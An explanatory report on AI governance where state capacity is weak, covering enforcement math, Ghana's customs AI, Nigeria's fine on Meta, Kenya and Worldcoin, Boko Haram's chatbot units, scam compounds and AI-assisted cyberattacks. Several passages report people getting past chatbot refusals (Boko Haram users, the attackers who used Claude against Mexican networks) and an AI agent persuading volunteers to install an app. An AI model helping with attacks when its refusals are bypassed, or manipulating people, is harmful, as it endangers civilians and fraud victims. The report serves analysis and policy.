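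In terms of the formula, the experiment raised the chance of detection without raising the chance of a sanction. A weak-capacity state that hired ten AI inspectors and changed nothing else could expect something similar. The comparison has limits, because an official can get some idea of a factory from its smoke and its history, while two loan-scoring programs look the same from the outside. AI inspectors would probably start with even less information than the Gujarat officials had, which makes complaints from the public more important as a guide. (Incentives matter too: a separate Gujarat experiment, on how plants paid their pollution auditors, had larger effects.)

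### From complaint to proof

After someone complains, an official has to establish what happened. Ghana's customs service shows how quickly software can get ahead of officials' ability to do this. In February 2026, the Ghana Revenue Authority installed Publican AI at Tema Port (Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng, *Africa's AI Governance Gap*, allAfrica, 2026). It compares import declarations with global trade databases and flags suspicious ones before the goods clear customs. Customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks.

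The state had become much better at detecting other people's errors but hardly any better at examining its own. Traders could not find out how the system arrived at its valuations. All disputes went to one secretariat in Accra that met twice a week, so an importer whose goods the system flagged on a Monday waited until Thursday for a hearing. In April, freight forwarders and trade bodies went on strike over the lack of a working appeals process.

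A regulator also needs the legal right to inspect a system. Private operators are due to take over parts of Ghana's state electricity company by early 2027, starting with billing and revenue collection, and will probably use software to flag tampered meters. An energy engineer writing in Ghanamma wants the contracts to give the regulator the right to audit any model that affects a customer's bill or supply. Without such a clause, the regulator would need the company's consent. Access is even harder to get when the developer is abroad and has no contract with the government.

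Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, put written questions to 27 Nigerian lawyers and held a group discussion with seven more. Both groups had limited confidence that the country's institutions could govern AI. The 27 were volunteers from a chat group of about 400, so they may have been unusually interested or worried. Nigeria's record is also better than their mood suggests, since it fined a large commercial bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024 for breaking the data protection law. But a bank can't easily ignore a fine because it has branches, a licence and money in the country, while a foreign technology company may have none of these.

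### Nigeria and Meta

In 2021, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission began investigating WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta, over a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy. More than three years later, in July 2024, the commission fined Meta $220 million after finding that the company shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and gave them less control over it than it gave Europeans. Meta appealed, and in April 2025 a specialist tribunal upheld the fine and gave the company 60 days to pay.

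Nigeria had managed to impose a sanction, which is rare for a lower-middle-income country facing one of the world's largest companies. Meta then stated in court papers that it might have to shut Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. Two smaller Nigerian penalties brought the total it faced to about $290 million. Meta mainly objected to the data protection commission's demand that it get approval before moving personal data out of the country, which it called unrealistic. That objection may have had merit, but a threat to leave puts pressure on a government either way, because small businesses and families depend on these services and would blame the regulator for losing them.

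Meta did not carry out the threat when the deadline passed. In October 2025 it moved to settle the data protection commission's separate $32.8 million case out of court. It is unclear whether Nigeria has since collected the whole $220 million, but any payment was bound to come late. If a company can earn 10% a year on its capital, paying a fine four years after an investigation starts costs it about a third less than paying it at once.

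Nigeria also had unusual bargaining power because Meta would have lost a lot by leaving a country with more than 200 million people and a huge number of Facebook users. If a country of five million passed the same law and reached the same verdict, a company might find it cheaper to leave.

### Kenya and Worldcoin

Kenya had a dispute with Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI that scans people's irises to prove they are human and not AI. It gave people in Kenya cryptocurrency worth about $50 for a scan, and about 350,000 people accepted, by the government's count. In May 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company to stop collecting the scans. It resumed at its global launch that July, and crowds queued in Nairobi.

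The order to stop had no effect until other parts of the state acted. In early August the interior ministry suspended the project, and police raided a warehouse and seized equipment. A parliamentary committee later recommended shutting the project down. The criminal investigation ended without charges in June 2024, but a lawsuit by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civic group, continued. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that Worldcoin had collected the data unlawfully, partly because consent induced by money was not valid. The court gave the company seven days to delete the data under the data commissioner's supervision.

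The case ended 21 months after the suspension with an order to delete the data and no fine. Deletion was arguably more useful to the 350,000 people than a fine paid to the treasury, but it is hard to verify, because a commissioner who watches an official wipe a server cannot easily confirm that no copy remains abroad.

The two cases also show why a company's physical presence matters. Worldcoin needed machines and staff on Kenyan streets, so the police could halt it within days of the ministry's decision. The police could do little about a free chatbot that runs on servers overseas. Neither government needed an AI law, since Nigeria relied on competition and consumer law and Kenya on its data protection act. Kenya may still pass one. A bill published in June 2026 would create an AI commissioner, according to the consultancy EY (2026).

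### What a bigger fine can do

A government that can't afford more inspectors might instead raise the fine, which costs it almost nothing. In the invented weaker state, a fine of $10 million would have an expected value of $120,000, enough to deter the company that stood to gain $100,000. To match the stronger state's expected value of $302,000, it would need a fine of about $25 million. Raising the fine may work against a wealthy local company with no friends in government.

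Raising a fine tenfold raises the expected penalty tenfold only if the four probabilities stay the same. A company facing the larger fine has more reason to hire lawyers, pay a bribe or threaten to leave, and a court may hesitate to impose a penalty that would bankrupt an employer. If the chance of a sanction fell from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of collection from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected penalty from a $10 million fine would be $12,000, the same as from a $1 million fine at the original probabilities. A small company might not have $10 million, and any part of a fine that exceeds its assets adds no deterrence.

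A bigger fine also does not uncover harm any sooner, so the victims of an unnoticed fault lose money for just as long. A company that breaks a rule by mistake is not weighing costs against benefits, so the threat of a bigger fine affects it only if the company responds by checking its system more carefully.

The same increase in probability raises the expected penalty most when it is made at the weakest step. Raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the expected penalty by half, to $18,000, while raising the chance of collection from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by a fifth, to $14,400. Better detection also shortens the time that a fault lasts. Neither change makes much difference alone, which explains the Gujarat result. If the weaker state raised all four chances by 0.1, the expected penalty would reach $36,000, three times the original but still far below the company's $100,000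 gain.

### How rich countries compare

Rich countries have these problems too. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states had formally named the bodies to enforce its AI Act by the August 2025 deadline, according to Chowdhury and Das. By 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees many American technology companies for the whole EU, had imposed billions of euros in fines but collected only a small part of them because the companies appealed.

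The countries in between also have more rules than they can enforce. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models in those jurisdictions had authority to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to have their models evaluated.

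The difference is therefore one of degree, but it is large. Chowdhury and Das cite an index of 40 countries in which high-income countries lead middle-income countries by more than 40 percentage points in the ability to put AI regulation into practice. The index leaves out most of the weakest states. Rich countries also have more to fall back on when an AI regulator is late or timid. A German who loses a benefit because of faulty software can go to an administrative court, a data protection authority or a newspaper, and an official will probably have to answer. Orembo makes the same point about transparency reports and voluntary commitments, which are useful where courts, regulators and the press act on disclosures. In a country without them, a company can publish an honest report of its system's failures and face no consequences.

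## Armed groups that use commercial AI models

Fines and court orders can influence a company but have little effect on an armed group already at war with the state. Nigeria's competition regulator was able to fine Meta $220 million, while the country's army has been fighting the jihadist insurgents known as Boko Haram in the northeast since 2009.

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher on technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a field study of how Boko Haram uses commercial chatbots. The name Boko Haram covers two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) belongs to the international Islamic State network, and the other faction is usually called JAS, after the initials of its Arabic name.

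### The Cambridge study

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions in northeast Nigeria, according to the study summary in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, so some of them had been closer to the AI work than ordinary fighters.

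Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives mainly 2023 and 2024. The earlier dates are probably when the AI use described in the interviews took place. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in an interview eNCA published as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the accounts covered AI use in 2023 and 2024 and that one former member could speak about 2025.

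Foreign jihadists brought in much of the skill. Former ISWAP members said these trainers ran repeated sessions, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers also supplied laptops and helped with accounts. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a workshop in 2023 or 2024 where a former commander first saw OpenAI's logo. The sessions began in 2023, so organised training had reached a war zone within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. JAS members said they learned from other jihadist contacts.

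Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the teams at 5 to 20 people, and The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* describes their members as trusted weapons specialists and engineers. The units managed a pool of accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, again with help from abroad. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they sent questions to a commander or the AI unit, which sent back the answers.

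Each of Boko Haram's military leaders commands around 400 fighters, according to ISS Today's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*. A 20-person unit that used AI to answer questions from ten such leaders would influence how roughly 4,000 people fight, but it would hardly register in national statistics on AI use.

The units used AI before, during and after attacks to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, plan raids and review what had gone wrong. Much of the advice was ordinary. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. ISWAP also asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases, a stunt fighters had seen in a film. Eighteen men died practising and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every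 major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

Former members said AI had also helped them make more powerful explosives, a use that safeguards should plainly block. The chatbots sometimes refused to help with weapons and attack planning, but the former members said trained users could usually get around the refusals.

### How much AI helped

The study relies on the memories of people who have left an armed group, and they may exaggerate its abilities or tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear. Juelich had worked on the subject for almost a decade, which should have helped her judge their accounts. *Caucasian Foreign Fighters Confirmed in ISWAP's Ranks in Nigeria* (Zenn, 2026) cites recent ISWAP photographs that appear to show white foreign fighters, and the arrest of another by Cameroonian forces. This evidence makes the accounts of foreign trainers more believable, though it doesn't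 show that any of the foreigners taught AI. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

The bigger gap in the evidence is that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks. She also does not claim that it enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. A former member may correctly remember that explosions got bigger after the unit consulted a chatbot, but the chatbot may not have been the cause. The foreign trainers also provided expertise, and the bomb-makers were gaining experience anyway.

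The accounts also mostly concern models from 2023 and 2024. Developers may have strengthened their safeguards since then, but the models have also become much more capable, and a study of former members cannot show which change has mattered more.

ISWAP became more successful soon afterwards. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) reports that it overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025. But the resurgence is poor evidence about AI's effect, because most of the interviewees had left by then and there are several other explanations. Analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *ISIS on the march in Nigeria after years on defense* describe an overstretched army with serious cross-border problems. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had also left the West African regional bloc, which made cooperation against jihadists harder. ISWAP commanders gathered information by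 sending men into the target community days before an assault, which doesn't require a chatbot.

### What the weak state contributed

The insurgents had a safe place to hold a workshop for 50 commanders because the Nigerian state does not control all of its territory. The factions also run their own police services. These mainly keep order within the group, but they also have agents who live in nearby communities as farmers, traders or artisans and pass on information. In some villages, the insurgents may have better intelligence than the government.

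Residents who give the army information take a large risk, and those it cannot protect have little reason to report a stranger with a laptop. The government of Borno, the state at the centre of the insurgency, has been moving displaced people back to their home areas, and The New Humanitarian's *Boko Haram Is Back, and Nigeria's IDP Return Policy Is in Trouble* describes these returns as lacking adequate security.

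The payments were also hard to detect. A chatbot subscription typically costs about $20 a month, too little to attract a bank's attention. Contacts outside Nigeria helped manage the accounts, so some of the money may never have passed through a Nigerian bank. The New Humanitarian reports that West African jihadists also use cryptocurrency and the satellite internet service Starlink, so they can do without local banks and phone networks for some purposes. Stronger financial supervision in Nigeria would have caught only some of the chatbot payments. The countries where the contacts lived may have had a better chance of catching them.

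Arrests matter partly because they let police search suspects' phones. With few arrests, outsiders learned about the AI units mainly from people who had left the group. The public first got a detailed account in July 2026, when Juelich described practices that had begun in 2023. Nigerian or foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but if so, they did not make it public.

Even a soldier who captured one of the laptops would have had no obvious place to report it. A developer in California can close an account if it learns what the user is doing, but Nigeria has no well-known office that passes such evidence to AI companies. Rich countries have not solved this problem either. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers each hold some of the relevant information, and that nobody has a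 safe way to combine it. She proposes a centre where company representatives and officials with security clearance would share information. If the centre admitted only officials from the developers' home countries, it would exclude the Nigerian army, which is the most likely to find such laptops.

### A similar plot in a strong state

A group that tried to copy Boko Haram's methods in Britain would meet obstacles almost from the start. Border officers could stop and question its foreign trainers. A meeting of fifty supporters might include an informer, and shops and suppliers might report purchases of weapons materials to the police. Eighteen deaths during motorcycle practice would lead to a police investigation and an inquest. If an AI developer noticed the group's questions to its model, it would know which police force to contact.

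After an attack, British police could arrest the surviving attackers and seize their devices, and prosecutors could use the chat records in court. Boko Haram's AI units could study a failed raid and advise on the next one. The chance to try again may be the main advantage an armed group has in a weak state, because advice is more useful when the group can test it and ask again.

Britain also has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The reviewer's *Annual Report 2023* covers investigations, arrests, port stops and trials, and considers whether existing law is adequate for seven kinds of terrorist harm that might come from generative AI.

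British security has still missed threats. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II after discussing the attempt with a chatbot. The conversations did not lead anyone to stop him before he reached the castle. He later received a nine-year sentence. Nair reports that, as of July 2025, the reviewer, Jonathan Hall, knew of no other case in which a chatbot had conversed with someone planning an attack. Hall acknowledged that the lack of attacks could mean the issue was overblown.

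The number of documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025, according to research summarised by Small Wars Journal. These records probably come disproportionately from countries where investigators can search suspects' devices, so they would tend to miss AI use by groups like Boko Haram, just as incident databases miss other AI harms in states with weak capacity.

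A small calculation shows how the strength of the state changes what AI does for a plot. If the authorities have a chance *s* of stopping the plot at each of *n* stages, and a plot that survives them all succeeds with probability *q*, then:

chance of success = (1 − *s*)ⁿ × *q*

Suppose there are five stages, and *s* is 20% in the stronger state and 3% in the weaker one. AI advice raises *q* from 30% to 36%. But using a commercial chatbot leaves a record with its developer, which may give the authorities a sixth chance to step in.

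| Chance that the plot succeeds | Stronger state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9.8% | 25.8% |
| With AI that leaves no record | 11.8% | 30.9% |
| With a commercial chatbot that leaves a record | 9.4% | 30.0% |

In the stronger state, the record hurts the plotters slightly more than the advice helps them, so they would do better to avoid commercial chatbots. In the weaker state, the record hardly matters. An open-weight model running on the group's own computer leaves no record with a developer, so it would help the plotters in both states, adding about five percentage points in the weaker state and two in the stronger.

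The numbers are invented, and a small change in them could reverse the result in the stronger state. If AI raised *q* to 40% instead of 36%, the plotters there would gain from using a commercial chatbot despite the record. The sixth chance exists only if the developer notices the conversation and tells the police in time.

### Drones

Most drones used by armed groups don't need AI, though they often appear in discussions of AI and terrorism. Islamic State fighters in Iraq dropped small explosives from hobby drones in 2016 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. A person steers such a drone by remote control while watching its video feed. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) began similar attacks on Nigerian bases in late 2024.

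Armed groups can use AI to plan attacks without building it into their weapons. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* lists drone-delivered explosives among the subjects on which Boko Haram reportedly got help from AI. The war in Ukraine has produced several examples of drones that use AI to recognise or follow a target by themselves. Press accounts of Juelich's findings describe nothing similar in northeast Nigeria.

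Counts of drone attacks are a poor measure of how armed groups use AI, because a witness can report that a drone hit a base but not whether its operator consulted a chatbot beforehand.

The history of drones is a more useful guide to how AI skills may spread. Juelich thinks these skills are moving through the same jihadist networks that have long carried drone knowledge, weapons skills and tactics, though it is still unclear how far they have spread and which other groups have received training. ISWAP began using armed drones about eight years after Islamic State did in Iraq, but it received AI training within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. The comparison is crude because groups have to import and maintain drones, while using a chatbot takes only a laptop, an account and an internet connection.

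### Mass-casualty weapons

Some of the former members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some expressed openness to them. Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to ADF Magazine, and the group's use of AI remains conventional. Juelich treats the interest as a warning. It is a reason to watch the group, but the absence of any known weapon is also consistent with large obstacles to acquiring one.

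Some of those obstacles are social. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that groups with close ties to local people have reason to avoid catastrophic violence, because it could alienate the communities that supply their recruits and resources. Boko Haram depends on such ties, since relatives and friends provide much of its information, but its factions have still massacred villagers. ISWAP broke with JAS in 2016 partly over the killing of Muslim civilians, so the restraint is probably stronger for ISWAP, though it may not be enough to prevent catastrophic violence by either faction.

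A group also needs equipment, materials and people who can do difficult work reliably, and AI advice does not supply them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole set, a difference that was not statistically significant.

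So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on average on individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that it was about 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was about 0.7 to 2.6, so the true effect could have been negative or quite large. The result rules out the idea that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but little else.

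The trial could overstate or understate what Boko Haram can do. Its participants had a working laboratory, which insurgents in the bush do not. But Boko Haram's AI units include experienced technical staff who work together for months and get outside coaching, and anyone starting now would have better models than the trial's novices did. A negative result from 2025 is therefore reassuring about that period, but only mildly so about the next few years.

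Weak laboratory oversight could increase the risk. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics, found that 94% had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either peaceful or harmful ends. That 94% includes many capable states, so the lack of national oversight does little to distinguish weak states from capable ones. They more likely differ in whether anyone checks who enters a laboratory and what leaves it, and a government that struggles to inspect its factories will probably struggle with that too.

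However, weak state capacity also creates physical obstacles for armed groups. Places that governments do not control tend to have unreliable electricity, few specialist suppliers and few trained scientists, so a group that has escaped the police has usually also moved away from the resources it would need. A war that reached a city with a well-equipped laboratory would remove much of this protection.

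Conventional attacks are a much more likely use of AI. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the last decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke similarly conclude in a Hudson Institute paper that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately more severe, though small gains can add up. Those gains have longer to accumulate in weak states because terrorist groups there survive longer and attack more often, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes.

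## Fraud and cyberattacks where police and incident response are thin

Unlike insurgents in Nigeria, who have to hide from the army, fraud syndicates in parts of Southeast Asia often don't have to hide, because whoever controls the territory protects them. They work from scam compounds, guarded sites where managers make hundreds or thousands of workers defraud strangers online.

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office, describes compounds of more than 500 acres with their own supermarkets, casinos and armed guards. It cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries, most of them deceived by recruiters about the job or its conditions. About 74% of the compounds are in the Mekong region, which includes Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

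A common scheme is romance baiting. A syndicate worker befriends a stranger by text message, builds trust over weeks and then recommends a cryptocurrency site that the syndicate secretly runs. The site shows fake profits, so the victim keeps paying in.

### Who protects the compounds

In eastern Myanmar, a militia called the Karen National Army protects fraud operations. The United States sanctioned it as a transnational criminal organisation in May 2025, and four months later sanctioned nine people who operated under its protection in Shwe Kokko, near the Thai border. In Laos, American, British and Canadian sanctions have covered people linked to a special economic zone, an area with its own business rules.

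Cambodia's government cannot blame such a militia for the compounds there. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors of compounds in several countries. Some had seen police enter and take payments from managers, and some said managers knew about raids in advance and hid or moved the workers. The sample is small, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) also judged that large compounds could not exist without "some official complicity".

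The same governments make it harder for outsiders to learn what is happening. According to OHCHR, authorities in the region have charged investigative journalists with incitement, and most anti-trafficking laws there don't cover people whom traffickers force to commit crimes. Workers who escape may be fined or detained, so they have little reason to go to the police.

Cambodia began a year-long crackdown on scam compounds in July 2025. Amnesty International counted 86 compounds there in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier (South China Morning Post, *Cambodia’s ‘performative’ crackdowns fail to stop scam centres*, 2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of them (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). In August the government said it had shut more than 700 compounds and was holding over 3,400 suspects for trial (CNA, *Cambodia says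 it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds*, 2026). The government and Amnesty probably define a compound differently, since their counts are so far apart.

Detaining 3,400 people takes a fair amount of coercive capacity, so Cambodia's earlier inaction looks at least partly like a lack of will. Cambodia still has trouble keeping the syndicates out. Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, describes operators regrouping in Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan. Others moved into villas, which a UNODC analyst said would make them much harder to find (Fortune, *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech*, 2026).

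### How much money

UNODC estimated that scam losses in East and Southeast Asia were $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023 (UNODC, 2024). Its estimate for 2025 is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, but this also covers Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). Adding two countries with about 32 million people between them can't explain much of the increase, though a change in method might.

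INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) puts worldwide fraud losses in 2025 at $442 billion, a figure it takes from an anti-scam alliance. The figure is rough because many victims are too ashamed to report, and it does not measure how much of the loss is due to AI.

### What AI does in a compound

The best evidence on how scam operations use AI comes from people who worked inside them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors, between 2022 and 2025. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

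Scam workers pasted victims' messages into a chatbot and asked for replies. They also used it to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and to rewrite rough drafts in the style of someone such as a wealthy professional. When a victim wanted proof that the person was real, workers used face-swapping software to get through short video calls. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government, which suggests the managers worried less about OpenAI's monitoring.

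Gressel and colleagues found no compound that had automated a whole scam. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described experiments such as having one worker run several AI-written conversations at once. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model, though that may have changed since.

The researchers also tested whether a model could build trust by itself. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, believing both were human, though one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (four people) for the human. However, the human partners had only six hours of training, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. The experiment shows that the AI could pass as a friend for a week, but it is weak evidence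 that AI would outperform an experienced scammer.

Commercial filters designed to catch harmful text flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because most of the messages are friendly and contain nothing harmful on their own.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

INTERPOL's report describes AI-enabled fraud as 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud, but the figure is based on revenue rather than profit. It comes from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, which compared scam operations that had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency to those with no visible link to AI sellers. The first group took in $3.2 million per operation and the second $719,000, according to Investment Executive.

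The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the operations with AI tools also made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the rest. They made about nine times as many transfers a day but only 4.5 times as much money. If both groups ran for equally long, their average transfer was about half as large. AI may have helped these operations grow, or large operations may be more likely to buy AI tools.

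UNODC's 2024 report cites a rise of more than 600% in mentions of deepfakes on the online platforms it monitored, but this only measures how much people discussed or advertised deepfakes. INTERPOL warns that AI agents can run entire fraud schemes, but the steps it lists, such as breaking into systems and setting a ransom, are part of hacking and extortion rather than romance baiting.

Recruitment advertisements suggest that AI has not yet replaced scam workers hired for their looks or language skills. The UNODC report that Koroleva covers found advertisements for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and other European languages, whom syndicates would have little need for if machine translation were enough. Le describes an advertisement from late October 2026 that offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a night-shift "modelling" job in Pakistan. A Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed thousands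 of such posts interprets them as recruitment for romance-scam video calls.

### If software replaces the workers

In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust. If software did all of that work, about 39 people would be left to close the deals, launder the money and manage the rest, and a group that small would not need a walled town or a militia to guard it.

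Replacing workers in scam compounds with AI would free many trafficked people, or at least spare future ones. The business would also depend less on weak states, because 39 people can work from a few apartments almost anywhere. Police in richer countries would then have to find small operations, whereas today's are easier to spot because of their size. Raids on compounds may hasten the change by making forced labour more expensive.

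Africa already has many smaller fraud operations. An INTERPOL-led crackdown in 16 African countries in December 2025 and January 2026 led to 651 arrests. CircleID's opinion piece *Africa’s AI Governance Crisis Is Not a Regulatory Gap* reports that police seized $4.3 million, less than a tenth of the roughly $45 million lost to the schemes. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers worldwide. At that rate, the expected penalty is close to zero even where the law sets severe sentences.

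### Faster attacks, slow repairs

Cyberattacks on governments depend on exploiting software flaws before the governments fix them. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, its maker releases a repair, called a patch, which every organisation using the software has to install. Meanwhile, attackers work out how to exploit the flaw on machines that still lack the patch. AI can greatly speed up that work, since much of it is reading and writing code. AI can also help the software maker find and fix flaws sooner, but a ministry does not benefit until someone installs the patch.

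A machine is exposed for the time it takes to patch minus the time attackers need. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Days to install a patch | Days exposed if attackers need 30 days | Days exposed if attackers need 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ministry | 14 | 0 | 11 |
| Thinly staffed ministry | 200 | 170 | 197 |

The well-staffed ministry is no longer fully protected, while the other, already exposed for months, is now exposed for 16% longer. On this measure, AI makes a larger relative difference to the better-defended government.

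A thinly staffed ministry may have been safe partly because it was not worth attacking. If a skilled gang can attack only 50 organisations a year, it will choose rich ones, but if AI lets it attack 500, it may also attack a poor country's tax office. For weak states, the larger number of attacks is probably the bigger danger.

Daily Sabah's opinion column *Whom will the militarization of AI serve?* cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders took an average of 98 minutes to move from the first computer to others in 2021, and 29 minutes in 2025. AI can't explain all of the fall, since chatbots only became widely available at the end of 2022. A response team that works 40 hours a week is on duty for 24% of the week, so most intruders who strike at a random hour will have more than 29 minutes before the team is back at work. Keeping one person on duty at all times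 takes about five staff, allowing for holidays and sickness.

### Two attacks on governments

According to the same column, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government networks, including those of the federal tax authority and the electoral institute, in December 2025 and January 2026. They got around Claude's safeguards and switched to ChatGPT when Claude was no longer enough. Each developer could see only its own part of the attack.

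The column concludes that clever prompts have replaced technical expertise, which is a lot to infer from one case. Its report that the attackers did not need previously unknown flaws is more useful, because it suggests that ordinary maintenance might have stopped some of the theft. Mexico is far from the weakest state, and a government with fewer specialists might not have noticed the loss.

The column's other example is malware that Russian military intelligence used against Ukrainian government networks. During the attack, the malware contacted an open model, which wrote commands for searching the network and copying documents. Ukraine has years of experience defending against Russian hackers, so it is a poor guide to how a country without that experience would cope.

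### Response teams on paper

Many countries have a national incident response team, which warns ministries about new security flaws and helps them after an attack. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these teams work. The most widely used assessment is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which its developers and partners have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors hold workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, and rate the country in five areas on a five-stage scale.

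*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) argues that these ratings measure institutions rather than the protection people get. A country can score well on public awareness for running a campaign, even if few people heard it. The paper's fieldwork was on smart-home devices in Jordan, so it doesn't test response teams directly. But it cites a study of Peru's incident response team, which found that standard maturity frameworks needed substantial reworking where resources are short. It also cites case studies from Uganda in which practice lagged behind national progress. A better measure of a response team would be the hours it takes to answer a call and the days it takes to restore a service.

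Defensive AI could help a small team more than a large one. A model that sorts alerts overnight or explains an unfamiliar warning does work that the team has nobody else to do. Someone still has to pay for it, connect it to the ministry's systems and act on what it finds. The Daily Sabah column recommends letting AI respond to attacks automatically, because humans are too slow. In a weak state, an AI system would then be in charge of shutting down government computers, and few people could tell when it had shut down the wrong ones.

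### Recovery

The same attack does more damage where few engineers can rebuild the systems and nobody has kept usable backups. In November 2022, an attack took most of Vanuatu's government network offline for about a month, and the small Pacific state needed Australia's help to recover. Officials kept much of the government working, though slowly, by going back to paper, telephone directories and typewriters.

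Vanuatu's typewriters also support the opposite argument, that a less digitised government has less to lose from a cyberattack, but the loss also depends on how long recovery takes. Suppose one government provides 80% of its services through computers and can restore them in 10 days, while another provides 20% and needs 60 days. The first loses the equivalent of 8 days of all its services, and the second loses 12. The losses would be about equal if the second provided only 13% of its services through computers.

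Paper records protect a government when its server goes down, but not when its data is stolen, because a leaked list of informants or HIV patients stays leaked after the server is restored. Many governments that use little AI already keep valuable records on computers. The most vulnerable are probably those that have moved their land register or payroll onto a server, thrown away the ledgers and never tested a backup.

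### When the victims live abroad

Scam compounds generally defraud people in other jurisdictions, according to INTERPOL, and their workers come from about 80 countries. This gives the host government less reason to act. Suppose $100 million spent on policing would prevent $1 billion in losses, 5% of which would fall on the host's own citizens. The host would pay $100 million to save its citizens $50 million, although the world as a whole would gain $900 million. Officials who take a share of the proceeds have even less reason to act.

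Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it and nobody can be kept from benefiting. For many public goods, what counts is the total of all contributions, as with cuts in carbon emissions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described another kind, the weakest-link public good, where the lowest contribution decides the result:

*G* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Here *G* is the protection everyone gets, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries. His example was a low-lying island where each family builds the stretch of sea wall along its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the others adds no protection.

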